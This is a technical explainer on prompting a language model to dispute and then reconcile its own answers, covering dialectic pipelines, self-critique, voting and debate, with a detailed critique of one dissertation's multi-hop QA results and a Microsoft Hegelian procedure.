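# Prompting a language model to argue against its own first answer: dialectic pipelines, self-critique and debate

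## The three steps and how to tell whether they help

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a written request, called a prompt. People usually ask it a question once and accept the answer. Researchers have looked for ways to get more correct answers from a model without retraining it, and one is to make the model argue with itself. A script sends the model a question, sends the answer back with a request to dispute or re-examine it, and then asks the same model to weigh both responses and settle on a final answer.

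The names for these steps come from a formula that writers commonly attribute to the philosopher Hegel. The thesis is the model's first, tentative answer. The antithesis is the pass that disputes or re-examines that answer, and the synthesis is the last pass, which reads both and commits to an answer. A dialectic pipeline is a procedure in which one model produces all three in separate passes. The extra passes require more computation, and they can make the answer worse as well as better, because a model that argues against a correct answer may abandon it.

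### One question through three passes

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, and a user asks how the final price compares with the original. The first prompt contains only this question, and the model might answer "the same, because the two changes cancel". The second prompt contains the question, that answer and an instruction to find what is wrong with the answer. The model objects that the cut applies to the higher price, so 100 becomes 120 and then 96. The third prompt contains the question, the answer and the objection. The model returns "4% lower", and the user sees only this last answer.

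Now suppose the first answer had been the correct one, "4% lower". The second prompt still asks for an objection, and the model may give a reasonable-sounding one, such as that equal percentages in opposite directions cancel. If the synthesis relies on that objection, the pipeline turns a right answer into a wrong one. Neither the model nor the script has an answer key, so the script can't include a warning that the first answer was right.

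The wording of the last prompt matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes one for a closely related procedure. It contains the question, the previous attempt and a critique, and asks for a new, correct solution. The model is to fix any errors the critique found, or keep the original logic if it found none. The prompt has no instruction for cases where the critique reports an error that doesn't exist. Such false criticisms are common. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials-science reasoning, they caused 69.6% of the cases in which five models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on review.

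### The same steps in people

Psychologists tried this on people first. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, without telling them that a second round would follow. Fifty of the students then saw their first estimates again and were told to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. The other 51 simply estimated again. Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each student's two estimates, a method they called "dialectical bootstrapping". Averaging cut the error of the first estimate by 4.1 percentage points in the dialectical group and by 0.3 in the other group. Averaging with another student's estimate would have cut it by 7.1. The gain depends on the two errors differing. If an event happened in 1800 and someone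 guesses 1810 and then 1820, the average is 1815, which is worse than the first guess. If the second guess is 1780 instead, the average is 1795, which is closer than either guess. When the second guess is on the opposite side of the true date from the first, it can be almost three times as far off and still improve the average.

Researchers dispute whether the instruction to argue against oneself caused the improvement. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, pointed out that students in the comparison group had repeated their first number about 20% of the time, against under 1% in the dialectical group. These repeats pulled the original measure of improvement towards zero. On a measure free of that effect, both groups improved by 5.1 years. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*,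 conceded that the advantage depends on the measure but defended their own, because the exercise was meant to get people to move off their first number. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, later had 285 people estimate facts about animals. The dialectical instruction reduced error more than the control did only when the researchers excluded the most extreme participants from the averages.

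The analogy with language models is loose in any case. The people produced numbers, which a researcher could average. Answers such as "the same" and "4% lower" have no useful average, so a synthesis usually has to choose between them, and averaging cannot cancel the errors. The passes also depend on one another, because the thesis is in the model's context when it writes the antithesis. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) similarly cautions that five estimates requested in one response are interdependent and should not be assumed to work like a person's separate guesses.

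### Related methods

Several other techniques are similar enough to the dialectic pipeline to be used in its place or compared with it. They differ in who argues, who decides, and what information the decider has.

Single-pass prompting means asking once and taking the answer. Nobody argues, and the model decides from the prompt alone.

In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning steps before its answer. It can do this in a single pass and may detect a mistake along the way, but no separate pass challenges the result.

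In self-critique, a model comments on its own output and then revises it, but it isn't required to argue against that output. The same model both criticises the answer and decides on the final version. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model has no outside information about whether the answer is right. Self-Refine, a well-known version, alternates between critique and rewriting.

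Self-consistency, or majority voting, samples several independent answers and keeps the most frequent one. The method involves no argument, and only each attempt's final answer counts toward the vote.

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model answer the question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. A vote often decides the final answer. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), each agent receives its own previous response and shortened versions of the other agents' responses, checks them, and answers again. A judge model receives the final responses only if the vote is tied.

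Oversight debate instead aims to let a weaker judge supervise stronger models. Two models argue opposite sides before a human or machine judge who knows less or is less able than they are, and the judge decides between them. The hope is that the arguments reveal enough of the truth for this supervision to work.

### Counting what the extra passes gain and lose

A pipeline can change the score in two ways: it can rescue a wrong first answer or spoil a right one. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers. The hold rate *h* is the share of correct first answers that survive the later passes, and the repair rate *r* is the share of wrong first answers that the later passes turn into correct ones. Then

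final accuracy = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

The extra passes help only if the repairs outnumber the losses, that is, if (1 − *a*) × *r* is greater than *a* × (1 − *h*). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the formula for self-correction in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, calling the hold rate the "confidence level" and the repair rate the "critique score". Reitich (2026) wrote it in terms of corrections and corruptions in *Correction and Corruption* and stressed that it is an accounting identity. It holds exactly for any set of questions, as long as the evaluator scores the same questions by the same rule before and after the extra passes.

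Suppose that *r* is 0.30 and *h* is 0.95, so the pipeline corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right answers wrong. On 2,000 questions with a first-answer accuracy of 0.80, it corrects 120 of the 400 wrong answers and makes 80 of the 1,600 right ones wrong, so accuracy rises to 0.82. With a first-answer accuracy of 0.95, it corrects only 30 of the 100 wrong answers and makes 95 of the 1,900 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls to 0.9175. The break-even first-answer accuracy is *r* / (1 − *h* + *r*), here about 0.857. With the same *r* and *h*, the pipeline raises accuracy below that point and lowers it above.

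The repair rate needed to break even rises steeply as the accuracy of the first answers, *a*, approaches 1. It equals the loss rate, 1 − *h*, multiplied by *a* / (1 − *a*). Reitich notes that this multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. A pipeline that starts at 0.95 and keeps 95% of its right answers would have to repair 95% of its wrong ones to stay at 0.95.

Running more rounds does not remove the limit. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assumed that each round uses only the latest answer and that both rates stay constant. Under these assumptions, accuracy converges on the break-even value from either side. With the rates above, a model that starts at 0.80 rises to 0.82 and then 0.833, while one that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.9175 and then about 0.896. Both eventually settle near 0.857. In real self-correction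 over five rounds, accuracy followed the predicted curves closely.

Published totals often don't show the rates at which a second look repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that one round of intrinsic self-correction took GPT-4, an OpenAI model, from 191 correct answers to 183 on 200 school arithmetic problems. Reitich works out that the second look repaired between none and all of the nine wrong answers and spoiled between eight and seventeen of the right ones. Finding the exact numbers requires the before-and-after result for each question.

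The worked example also assumes fixed rates, but real rates vary. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which are easy to fix on rereading, made up 62% of the mistakes of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but only 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. A wrong setup is harder to fix. If so, the repair rate tends to fall as accuracy rises, even though a more accurate model needs a higher repair rate for self-correction to help. Prompts also change the rates. Yang and colleagues found that telling a model to look for errors raised the repair rate but lowered the hold rate.

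Still, the basic pattern appears in practice. In *MatSciBench*, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. It lowered scores by 2.6% on easy questions, where most first answers were presumably already right, and by 1.1% on hard ones.

### What a fair comparison needs

Beating a single pass is weak evidence that a pipeline's steps help, because the pipeline uses more computation, which raises accuracy by itself. A fairer test is a comparison at matched compute, where each method gets the same number of calls or of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives the example of Self-Refine, which takes seven model calls with three rounds of critique and so should be compared with a vote among seven independent answers. For a three-pass dialectic pipeline, the simplest comparison is with a vote among three separate answers,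 although matching tokens is better when some passes run longer than others.

Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question and plotted the accuracy of voting against the number of tokens used. On school word problems, the smallest model scored 70.1% with one sampled answer and 80.9% with a vote over sixteen, without any critique. Mirzaei then compared each competing method with voting at the same number of tokens. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and ten were reliably worse. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the questions were all mathematics, so this is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. With 150 questions per test, the study would also have missed differences of less than about five percentage points.

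In one experiment, Mirzaei had a model produce eight answers, then compared asking it to pick the best with taking the most common of the same eight. Taking the most common answer did better by 5.3 to 17.3 percentage points for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was two points or less, too small to distinguish from chance. This is relevant to the synthesis step because it also asks a model to judge its own earlier text, and a model that judges poorly can fail to use a good answer.

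The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, so a claim that a method is "better at equal compute" means little unless it names the baseline. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 models and found that debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on school maths and 6.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both advantages disappeared when debate was compared with a vote among nine independent answers, which used about as much compute. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that voting did at least as well as debate at matched budgets, but that debate beat a single agent given the same budget for a long chain of thought.

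Reading the prompt also takes compute, and a synthesis prompt contains the thesis and the antithesis, whereas each vote needs only the question. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, which favors methods that reread their own work. When he counted input tokens as well, the deficit of picking the best of eight grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points in one setting.

A fair comparison matches the quality of the prompts as well as the compute. Suppose the antithesis prompt for the shop question includes a reminder to check which price each percentage applies to. If the final answer improves, the reminder may be the cause, and it could have gone into the first prompt with almost no extra compute. In the worked example, the pipeline raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82. If a better first prompt reaches 0.86 on its own, it beats the whole pipeline, and adding the two later passes at the same hold and repair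 rates lowers accuracy slightly, to 0.859. The sampling settings should match too. One of Mirzaei's models scored 61.3% on competition maths when it always took the likeliest next token and 55.7% when it sampled with some randomness. After correcting for the number of tests, he could not rule out chance, but the gap is larger than many of the gains that researchers attribute to an extra pass.

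## A thesis, antithesis and synthesis pipeline for questions that combine several sources

Multi-hop questions require a reader to find facts in several documents and combine them, whereas arithmetic problems like the shop price contain everything needed to answer them. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, a master's dissertation at the University of Trieste, Candussio (2026) built a three-pass pipeline for multi-hop questions. It raised accuracy by 27.3 percentage points in the first test and by as much as 42.1 in later ones. Most of that gain probably comes from an unusually poor first pass, and on many of the questions a single pass with written reasoning did almost as well as the whole pipeline.

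### The questions and the passages

The questions come from two public datasets. One is HotpotQA, whose questions require the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles. Its comparison questions compare two things, as in "Which magazine was started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women?" Its bridge questions require an intermediate fact. For example, to find the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, a reader has to learn that the company is the Oberoi Group and then that the Group's head office is in Delhi. Candussio used the first 352 comparison questions and the first 1,000 bridge questions in HotpotQA's training set.

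HotpotQA provides a correct answer to each question but no wrong ones. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was used to write one wrong alternative for each, making the questions multiple choice. For yes-or-no questions, the alternative was the opposite answer. Alternatives for the comparison questions sometimes had to be corrected by hand. For example, when the question is which city two buildings on named avenues are in and the answer is New York City, San Francisco is a more plausible alternative than Trieste.

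The alternative answers to the bridge questions stayed as Phi-3-mini wrote them, and some are easy to rule out. One question asks for a highway in Kentucky, and the options are U.S. 60, which is correct, and U.S. 50, which the passage never mentions. A model can get this right by checking which option occurs in the text, without combining any facts.

WikiHop is harder. Each question comes with its own list of candidates, in a few cases as many as 60, and the number of documents to combine varies. The documents were often too long for models that could read only about 4,000 tokens at once, so a long-context version of Phi-3-mini summarised them first. It completed the summary for only 330 of 1,000 questions, and Candussio kept only those. The summaries also lost information, which partly explains the low WikiHop scores below. In a later test on 92 questions with documents short enough to use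 whole, all three models did far worse with the summaries than with the original text.

In every pass, the model receives either the passages that the dataset marks as relevant or a summary of them. The experiment therefore tests how well a model reads and combines facts, but not whether it can find the right documents among many others.

### How the three passes work

The thesis must consist only of one of the options. The script enforces this with guidance, a library that restricts which token the model can produce next. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and guidance sets the score to minus infinity for every token that cannot begin or continue one of the options. The model then produces the highest-scoring token that remains. For the magazine question, it can produce only "Arthur's Magazine" or "First for Women", so it cannot write down the two founding dates and compare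 them. In the dissertation's example, the thesis is "First for Women", although the passage dates that magazine to 1989 and Arthur's Magazine to 1844.

The antithesis is free text of up to 500 tokens. Its prompt contains the question, the options, the passage and the thesis, labeled a "candidate answer". The model has to check the candidate and decide which option is most correct, and it may agree with the thesis. For the magazine question, Phi-3-mini replied that the answer should be Arthur's Magazine and gave the two dates as its reason.

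The synthesis prompt adds the antithesis, labelled a "suggestion", and asks for a final choice with an explanation. The model may pick an option that neither earlier pass proposed. This matters only on WikiHop, because the HotpotQA questions have just two options. Candussio compares the procedure to a student who answers a multiple-choice test, takes a break, writes notes beside each answer and then goes through the test once more. The last pass gives the model a chance to reject the antithesis if it mistakenly argues against a correct thesis.

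The antithesis and synthesis prompts also contain worked examples for the model to imitate. There are four variants:

- The baseline example asks whether the Sun is a star or a planet. The candidate answer is "a planet", and the reply says that the answer "should be" a star because the passage says so.
- The "is" variant changes "should be" to "is", to test whether a more confident antithesis has more influence on the synthesis.
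- The "cot" variant, named after chain of thought, goes through the options one by one and quotes the passage before it concludes.
- The "ctx" variant, short for context, first quotes what the passage says about each thing in the question. Its synthesis prompt has two examples, one in which thesis and antithesis agree and one in which they differ.

The Sun example, which the first three variants share, only shows the model overruling a wrong thesis, not keeping a correct one. The synthesis examples in all four variants have a correct antithesis, so none shows the model rejecting a bad one, even though the synthesis exists to handle that situation.

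The script has to convert free-text replies into options before it can score them. Phi-3-mini does this for all five models, because the Gemma models often didn't follow the instructions for this task. It receives the reply, the question, the options and the passage, and guidance makes it output the option that best matches the reply. Since it has enough information to answer the question itself, it could silently correct a wrong reply. It didn't in an example Candussio gives, where the antithesis said a man born in 1971 was born before a man born in 1908 and the extraction correctly returned the wrong name, but one example can't show how often corrections occur. Corrections would inflate the gain over the thesis, which needs no extraction, more than any gain over chain of thought, whose answers also went through extraction.

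### Large gains from a low start

Candussio tested five open-weight models from 2024: two from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the thesis and synthesis stages for the baseline variant.

| Model (parameters) | HotpotQA comparison | HotpotQA bridge | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 53.4 → 80.7 | 52.1 → 87.9 | 12.7 → 33.0 |
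| Phi-3-medium (14 billion) | 50.0 → 89.5 | 56.0 → 90.2 | 13.6 → 40.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2 billion) | 52.8 → 81.8 | 55.7 → 81.3 | 17.7 → 28.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B (9 billion) | 59.7 → 88.1 | 66.5 → 88.9 | 16.9 → 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion) | 48.3 → 87.2 | 49.8 → 91.9 | 12.4 → 37.7 |

Accuracy rose in all fifteen cases. The variants differed only modestly on HotpotQA. Making the tone more confident by replacing "should be" with "is" changed the comparison scores by less than a point. On WikiHop the choice of variant mattered more, and the plain baseline did best for the Phi models.

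The totals don't show how the later passes used the thesis. On the 352 comparison questions, Phi-3-mini's thesis was right 188 times and its synthesis 284 times. The later passes must have repaired at least 96 of the 164 wrong answers, and may have repaired all 164 while spoiling 68 right ones. A pipeline that ignored the thesis and answered each question afresh could also produce the same total, in which case the hold rate and the repair rate would both be 80.7%.

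### Why the first pass is so weak

Guessing between two options gives 50%, and eight of the ten thesis scores on HotpotQA are below 57%, even though the models were given the relevant passage. The models aren't allowed to reason in writing in the thesis step, but they are in the later passes. This restriction is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the low scores, because other researchers mostly don't find that written reasoning makes a large difference on questions of this kind.

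Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared chain of thought with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only its answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the reply and cut the model off a few words later, much as guidance keeps the model from reasoning in the thesis. Requested and forced answers can score very differently in mathematics, because models often ignore the request and write out their working. On competition problems, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain of thought when measured against its requested answers and 16.0 against its forced ones. On HotpotQA, the choice of baseline made little difference to the gain, which had a median of 0.7 points across 29 open-weight models.

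*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, and found no overall gain from chain of thought. But in Candussio's experiment, which used a different set of multi-hop questions, a single pass with chain of thought raised Gemma 2 2B's score on bridge questions from 55.7% to about 86%.

*Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) provides a closer comparison for Llama 3.1 8B. It tested the same model on HotpotQA questions, supplying the sentences needed to answer them. The model had no answer options and wrote no reasoning. Its answer matched the reference exactly on 60.11% of questions. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words, was 74.52, and chain of thought lowered it.

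A model that can produce the exact answer unaided on 60% of questions would score about 80% if it were given two options and guessed on the other 40%. Llama's thesis scored 48.3% on comparison questions and 49.8% on bridge questions. If it had scored 80% on both, the pipeline's gains would have been about 7 and 12 points, instead of the 39 and 42 the dissertation reports.

This estimate is rough because Barati and colleagues used different HotpotQA questions and supplied only the sentences needed, whereas Candussio supplied the two whole paragraphs. Extra text lowered F1 by 17 to 21 points when models received all the candidate paragraphs, usually ten. But two relevant paragraphs contain much less distracting text than ten, and even a loss that large would leave the model able to answer many questions correctly. The longer passages alone probably didn't reduce it to guessing.

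The restriction on tokens may be part of the problem. When Candussio asked the models an unrestricted question about Halley's Comet, Phi-3-medium began its reply with "The correct answer is". If a model's most likely first words are not one of the answer options, guidance discards them and picks among less likely tokens. The probabilities of those tokens may be a poor indication of which option the model would have named. The format of the prompt could also be at fault, but the printed code isn't enough to determine this, because its thesis function uses the text of the user's message before defining it and would stop with an error.

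The questions come from HotpotQA's public training set, which the models may have seen during their own training. In the dissertation, Candussio considers this improbable because the thesis scores are poor. A faulty first pass would undermine that inference, because the scores would then not measure what the models know.

Weak first prompts are a common flaw in studies of self-correction, but here the low starting point accounts for an exceptionally large share of the reported gain. A separate experiment in the dissertation gives further reason to distrust that gain.

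### Two options and 10% correct

Candussio also tried shortening the passages. A filter measured which words in a passage most influenced Phi-3-mini's output and kept only the sentences that contained the top 5% of words. The thesis scores hardly changed on comparison questions, but on bridge questions they fell to 9.7% for Phi-3-mini, 10.1% for Phi-3-medium and 7.4% for Llama.

According to the dissertation, accuracy fell because the filter often removed the sentence that connects two facts. One question is about the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife. The full passage says that Miller used the stage name Ewan MacColl, and that the American folk singer Peggy Seeger was married to MacColl. After filtering, nothing links Seeger to Miller. This would explain a fall to about 50%, since a model without the necessary information has to guess between the two options, but it cannot explain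 a fall to 10%, which requires the model to choose the wrong option systematically.

Something in the set-up probably caused that preference. If the script always listed the correct answer in the same position, a tendency to choose the other position could produce it. An error in recording the options or the answers could also produce it. The baseline pipeline scored 96.1%, 94.7% and 93.8% on the same filtered bridge passages, better than it did with the full text. So the filtered passages and the models' existing knowledge were together enough to identify the right answer almost every time.

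The thesis was wrong so often that a model could score about 90% just by rejecting it on every question. The Sun example shows this kind of rejection, so we can learn very little from the filtered results about whether the later passes weigh the evidence. Always rejecting the thesis can't explain the results with full passages, because the thesis was right about half the time there, and rejecting it every time would also score only about 50%.

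### What the antithesis and the synthesis each contribute

To see which pass produced the improvement, Candussio also scored the antithesis as if it were the final answer. In the baseline variant, averaged over the three sets of questions, the antithesis scored between 18.8 points (Gemma 2 9B) and 35.4 points (Llama) higher than the thesis. Going by the printed averages, the synthesis then added between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes with the antithesis, the first pass in which the model is allowed to write out its reasoning.

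Even the small contribution of the synthesis is doubtful, because the dissertation's figures are inconsistent. For Gemma 2 2B on WikiHop, the main results show accuracy rising by 10.6 points from thesis to synthesis. The appendix splits this into 16.5 points from the antithesis and 5.9 from the synthesis, which add up to 22.4. The totals match only if the synthesis lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. The same correction works for Gemma 2 9B, where 5.1 minus 0.9 gives the reported 4.2, and for Llama, where 25.9 minus 0.6 gives the reported 25.3. The appendix seems to be missing three minus signs. The Phi figures for WikiHop add up as printed.

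With those signs restored, the average effect of the synthesis in the baseline variant ranges from a loss of 1.4 points for Gemma 2 2B to a gain of 1.1 for Phi-3-mini. The corrected figures also show that the synthesis made three of the five models worse on WikiHop, the hardest set. Candussio, however, concludes that the synthesis is useful on harder questions and that it helps in the baseline variant, except for Gemma 2 2B on bridge questions.

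Even by the printed averages, the synthesis in the ctx variant lowers accuracy for three models, by 2.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, 2.6 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.1 for Llama. Candussio attributes such losses to overthinking. She advises stopping the cot and ctx variants after the antithesis when a question is easy, meaning that it has a short, well-chosen passage and needs few steps. She does not say how a script would recognise an easy question.

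Results for the separate datasets support this advice only for the cot variant. There, the synthesis lost up to 2.3 points on bridge questions but gained between 0.9 and 5.4 on WikiHop, as one would expect if a last check helps only with difficult questions. In the ctx variant, the same three models that lost on average also lost 5.9, 3.3 and 3.9 points on WikiHop. Llama and Gemma 2 2B lost more there than on either set of easier questions, so difficulty can't be the reason. Another possible cause is the longer synthesis prompt, which has two examples, and Candussio proposes testing it with only one. Until someone does, stopping after the antithesis looks sensible for Gemma and Llama in the ctx variant, however difficult the question.

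### The margin over chain of thought

Chain of thought is a stronger baseline than the thesis. Candussio gave each model one pass with the same passages and options, and with nearly the same Sun example as in the cot variant, but without the candidate answer. On HotpotQA, the pipeline used two more passes and was slightly more accurate in every case except Gemma 2 2B on bridge questions, where chain of thought was about two points better.

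The margins on WikiHop were larger: 15.6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 11.6 for Phi-3-mini, 10.6 for Phi-3-medium, 3.8 for Gemma 2 9B and 1.9 for Llama. Llama's margin is about six questions out of 330, too few to mean much.

These margins compare chain of thought with whichever pipeline variant scored highest for each model. Candussio discloses this choice, since the aim was to find out whether any version of the pipeline could beat chain of thought. But it favours the pipeline in two ways. The best of several variants was picked using the same questions that served for the comparison, while chain of thought had only one attempt. The winning variant also often used a different worked example. Comparing chain of thought with the cot variant is fairer because both use the same worked example. The dissertation's figures allow this comparison for WikiHop. The chain-of-thought scores in the table are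 the best pipeline scores minus the reported margins, and the cot scores come from adding up the changes in the appendix.

| Model | Best variant | Cot variant | Chain of thought | Cot variant's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 33.0 | 24.4 | 21.4 | +3.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 40.7 | 35.2 | 30.1 | +5.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.4 | 21.1 | 12.8 | +8.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.3 | 20.5 | 18.5 | +2.0 |
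| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 | −0.6 |

When both sides of the comparison use the same worked example, the margin falls by about half or more for every model, and Llama's disappears. If the cot figures in the appendix are also missing minus signs, the margins are even smaller. For Phi-3-mini, 8.6 of the 11.6 points are the difference between two versions of the three-pass pipeline with different worked examples. On WikiHop, the example that goes through the options one at a time seems to hurt this model. A single pass with the shorter baseline example might have recovered much of the difference, but the dissertation doesn't include that test.

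The pipeline also uses more computation, which is a second advantage. The thesis takes little computation to generate, since it is only a few words long, but the model writes an explanation in both later steps and reads the passage three times. The dissertation includes no comparison with a method that uses the same amount of computation, such as a vote among several chain-of-thought answers. Sprague and colleagues had already called for equal computation when chain of thought uses more than direct answering, and suggested letting the direct method combine answers from several prompts.

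Candussio argues that extra computation can't fully explain the gains, because the Gemma models went through the same number of passes and gained less. She attributes their smaller gains to their tendency to depart from the worked example and answer in their own style. The average gains fit this explanation. But Gemma 2 9B also had the best thesis scores on HotpotQA, so it had less room to improve there, and it finished close to the best models on both HotpotQA sets. It clearly fell behind only on WikiHop. The model families also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the steps.

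### What remains of the result

The experiment shows that these models answer multi-hop questions far better when they can write an explanation than when guidance restricts them to naming an option. The pipeline may also outperform a single chain-of-thought pass on WikiHop, by at most about 5 points for Phi-3-medium and 8 for Gemma 2 2B when the examples match. A tentative answer might help a small model focus when there are many candidates, but a second reading of the passage without one might help just as much.

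In the summary, Candussio names "self-debating" as the main driver of the gains, but the evidence is thin because the experiment never separates the effect of seeing a thesis from the effect of being allowed to reason. The dissertation notes that the antithesis can start from any thesis, including one written by hand or picked at random. A researcher could therefore easily test the thesis's effect by giving the antithesis prompt the model's own first answer, a random option, or no candidate at all, and comparing the scores. Equal scores would mean the thesis contributes nothing. The HotpotQA results are already close to the random condition, since most of the theses there were little better than a coin toss, and the pipeline and chain of thought scored almost the same on those questions.

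The result may not carry over to newer systems either. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Candussio lists tests on proprietary models as future work. Ariel and colleagues note that three leading developers no longer let users turn off reasoning in their newest flagship models. Such a model's first answer would already include the kind of reasoning that the thesis left out here, so the antithesis would have fewer easy mistakes to correct.

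## A Hegelian version with forced opposition

Candussio lets the second pass agree with the first answer, but *Self-reflecting Large Language Models* (Abdali, Goksen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft procedure in which the second pass is supposed to disagree. A model that has answered with high confidence tends to repeat its answer when asked to reflect. The instruction to disagree is meant to prevent this, but it risks losing correct answers.

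The procedure beat the best competing prompt in 15 of 20 combinations of model and test, by up to 7.3 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from forced opposition, because the maths prompt in one version of the paper calls for an opposing solution only if the first one is wrong.

### Hegel's idea and Popper's objection

For Hegel, an idea's opposition comes from the idea itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Dialectics* (2016) illustrates this with the opening of his logic. Pure Being is presence with no further description, which makes it indistinguishable from Nothing, so the thought of Being turns into its opposite. Becoming, the passage from one to the other, then unites them. Hegel's word for this is *aufheben*, usually translated "sublate", which means both to cancel and to preserve. Becoming replaces Being and Nothing, but its definition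 still depends on them. Hegel thought his method was better than Plato's because it doesn't need an objection from outside, whereas Plato's speakers, after refuting a definition, have to wait for someone to propose another.

The formula of thesis, antithesis and synthesis is a traditional reading of Hegel. Hegel himself called the stages the moment of understanding, the dialectical moment and the speculative moment. The formula fits Being, Nothing and Becoming, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against applying it dogmatically because many more transitions in his work fit it badly.

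The philosopher Karl Popper objected to the whole approach. In *Was ist Dialektik?* (Popper, 1940), first published in English, he agreed that contradictions drive progress, but only because people refuse to tolerate them. Anyone willing to accept a contradiction has no reason to change a theory when a critic points one out. They can also prove anything. Suppose someone believes both that the shop's final price equals the original price and that it doesn't. The first belief implies that either the prices are equal or the shop is on the Moon. The second belief rules out equal prices, so the shop is on the Moon.

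Popper also argued that a thesis doesn't produce its antithesis, which appears only when people take a critical attitude. He denied that the conflict between the two produces a synthesis, since a synthesis nearly always needs some new idea found in neither side. He described progress as trial and error, in which people propose many different theories, test them severely and discard the ones that fail. This process can start from several independent theories, whereas the dialectical scheme starts from one. Sampling several answers and testing each would be closer to his account than a dialectic pipeline is. Majority voting also uses independent attempts, but it doesn't test them.

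The Microsoft procedure differs from Hegel on both points. Abdali and colleagues acknowledge that their antithesis doesn't follow from the thesis by logical necessity, since the model chooses the perspective from which to object. In practice, they also side with Popper on contradictions, because they have the model remove them by qualifying the conflicting statements or rejecting some of them, whereas Hegel could let a statement remain true from one perspective and false from another.

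### How the procedure works

In round *i* of the procedure, the model reads the thesis *T*ᵢ and writes an antithesis *A*ᵢ. It then reads both and writes a synthesis *S*ᵢ, which becomes the thesis of the next round. Abdali and colleagues call these texts the proposition, the opposition and the unified response. They used the procedure to solve problems and develop new ideas, with up to three rounds for maths and five for ideas.

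For ideas, the model has to imagine a person with an opposed or unrelated perspective and write an antithesis that contradicts the thesis. An earlier version of the prompt had the model find a defect in the thesis and correct it. It listed four kinds:

- Part of the view isn't fully defined.
- The view leaves out relevant phenomena or examples.
- The view conflicts with phenomena it is supposed to cover.
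- The view can be defined only in relation to another view.

These are closer to Hegel than a bare instruction to disagree, because the objection has to start from a weakness in the thesis.

For maths, the same version has a checklist of common mistakes, such as wrong calculations, misread questions, skipped steps, wrong units and badly formatted answers. The model must write an opposing solution "if and only if" the proposed one is incorrect, and otherwise return it unchanged. This protects correct answers, but the antithesis may then agree with the thesis, as in Candussio's pipeline. If the published maths scores come from this prompt, they don't test forced opposition. The synthesis prompt still calls the two texts "opposing solutions" and has a heading for the defects of each, so the model may look for faults in an answer it has just correctly confirmed.

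In one printed example, John has 13 lego sets and sells them for $15 each to pay for video games. He buys eight games at $20 each and has $5 left. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first answered that he had no sets left, because he planned to sell all his toys. It had calculated that 13 sets would bring in $195 and that he had only $165, but it did not account for the difference. The antithesis raised the possibility that he might not have sold every set, divided $165 by $15 to get 11 sold, and concluded that two were left. The synthesis repeated this solution almost word for word. The antithesis had already corrected the error, and the two answers could not be unified because "none" and "two" can't both be right.

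The procedure also controls how random the model's writing is. A setting called temperature determines how often the model picks a less likely next token. Abdali and colleagues usually kept it at 0.5 for the antithesis. For the synthesis they tried both a constant temperature and one that falls from round to round:

τ(*i*) = τ₀ × exp(−θ*i*)

Here τ₀ is the starting temperature and θ sets how fast it falls. With τ₀ = 0.7 and θ = 0.3, the temperature is 0.70 in the first round, about 0.52 in the second and 0.21 in the fifth. The aim is to explore at the start and refine later. In a maths run of three rounds, the temperature falls only to 0.38, so it isn't surprising that the two schedules gave similar maths scores.

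When the task is to develop an idea, three other OpenAI models vote after each round on whether the synthesis is valid, meaning that it unified the two views as instructed, and whether it is novel compared with the thesis. The next round goes ahead only if a majority votes yes on both. The maths tests don't use this panel.

### What the formal conditions guarantee

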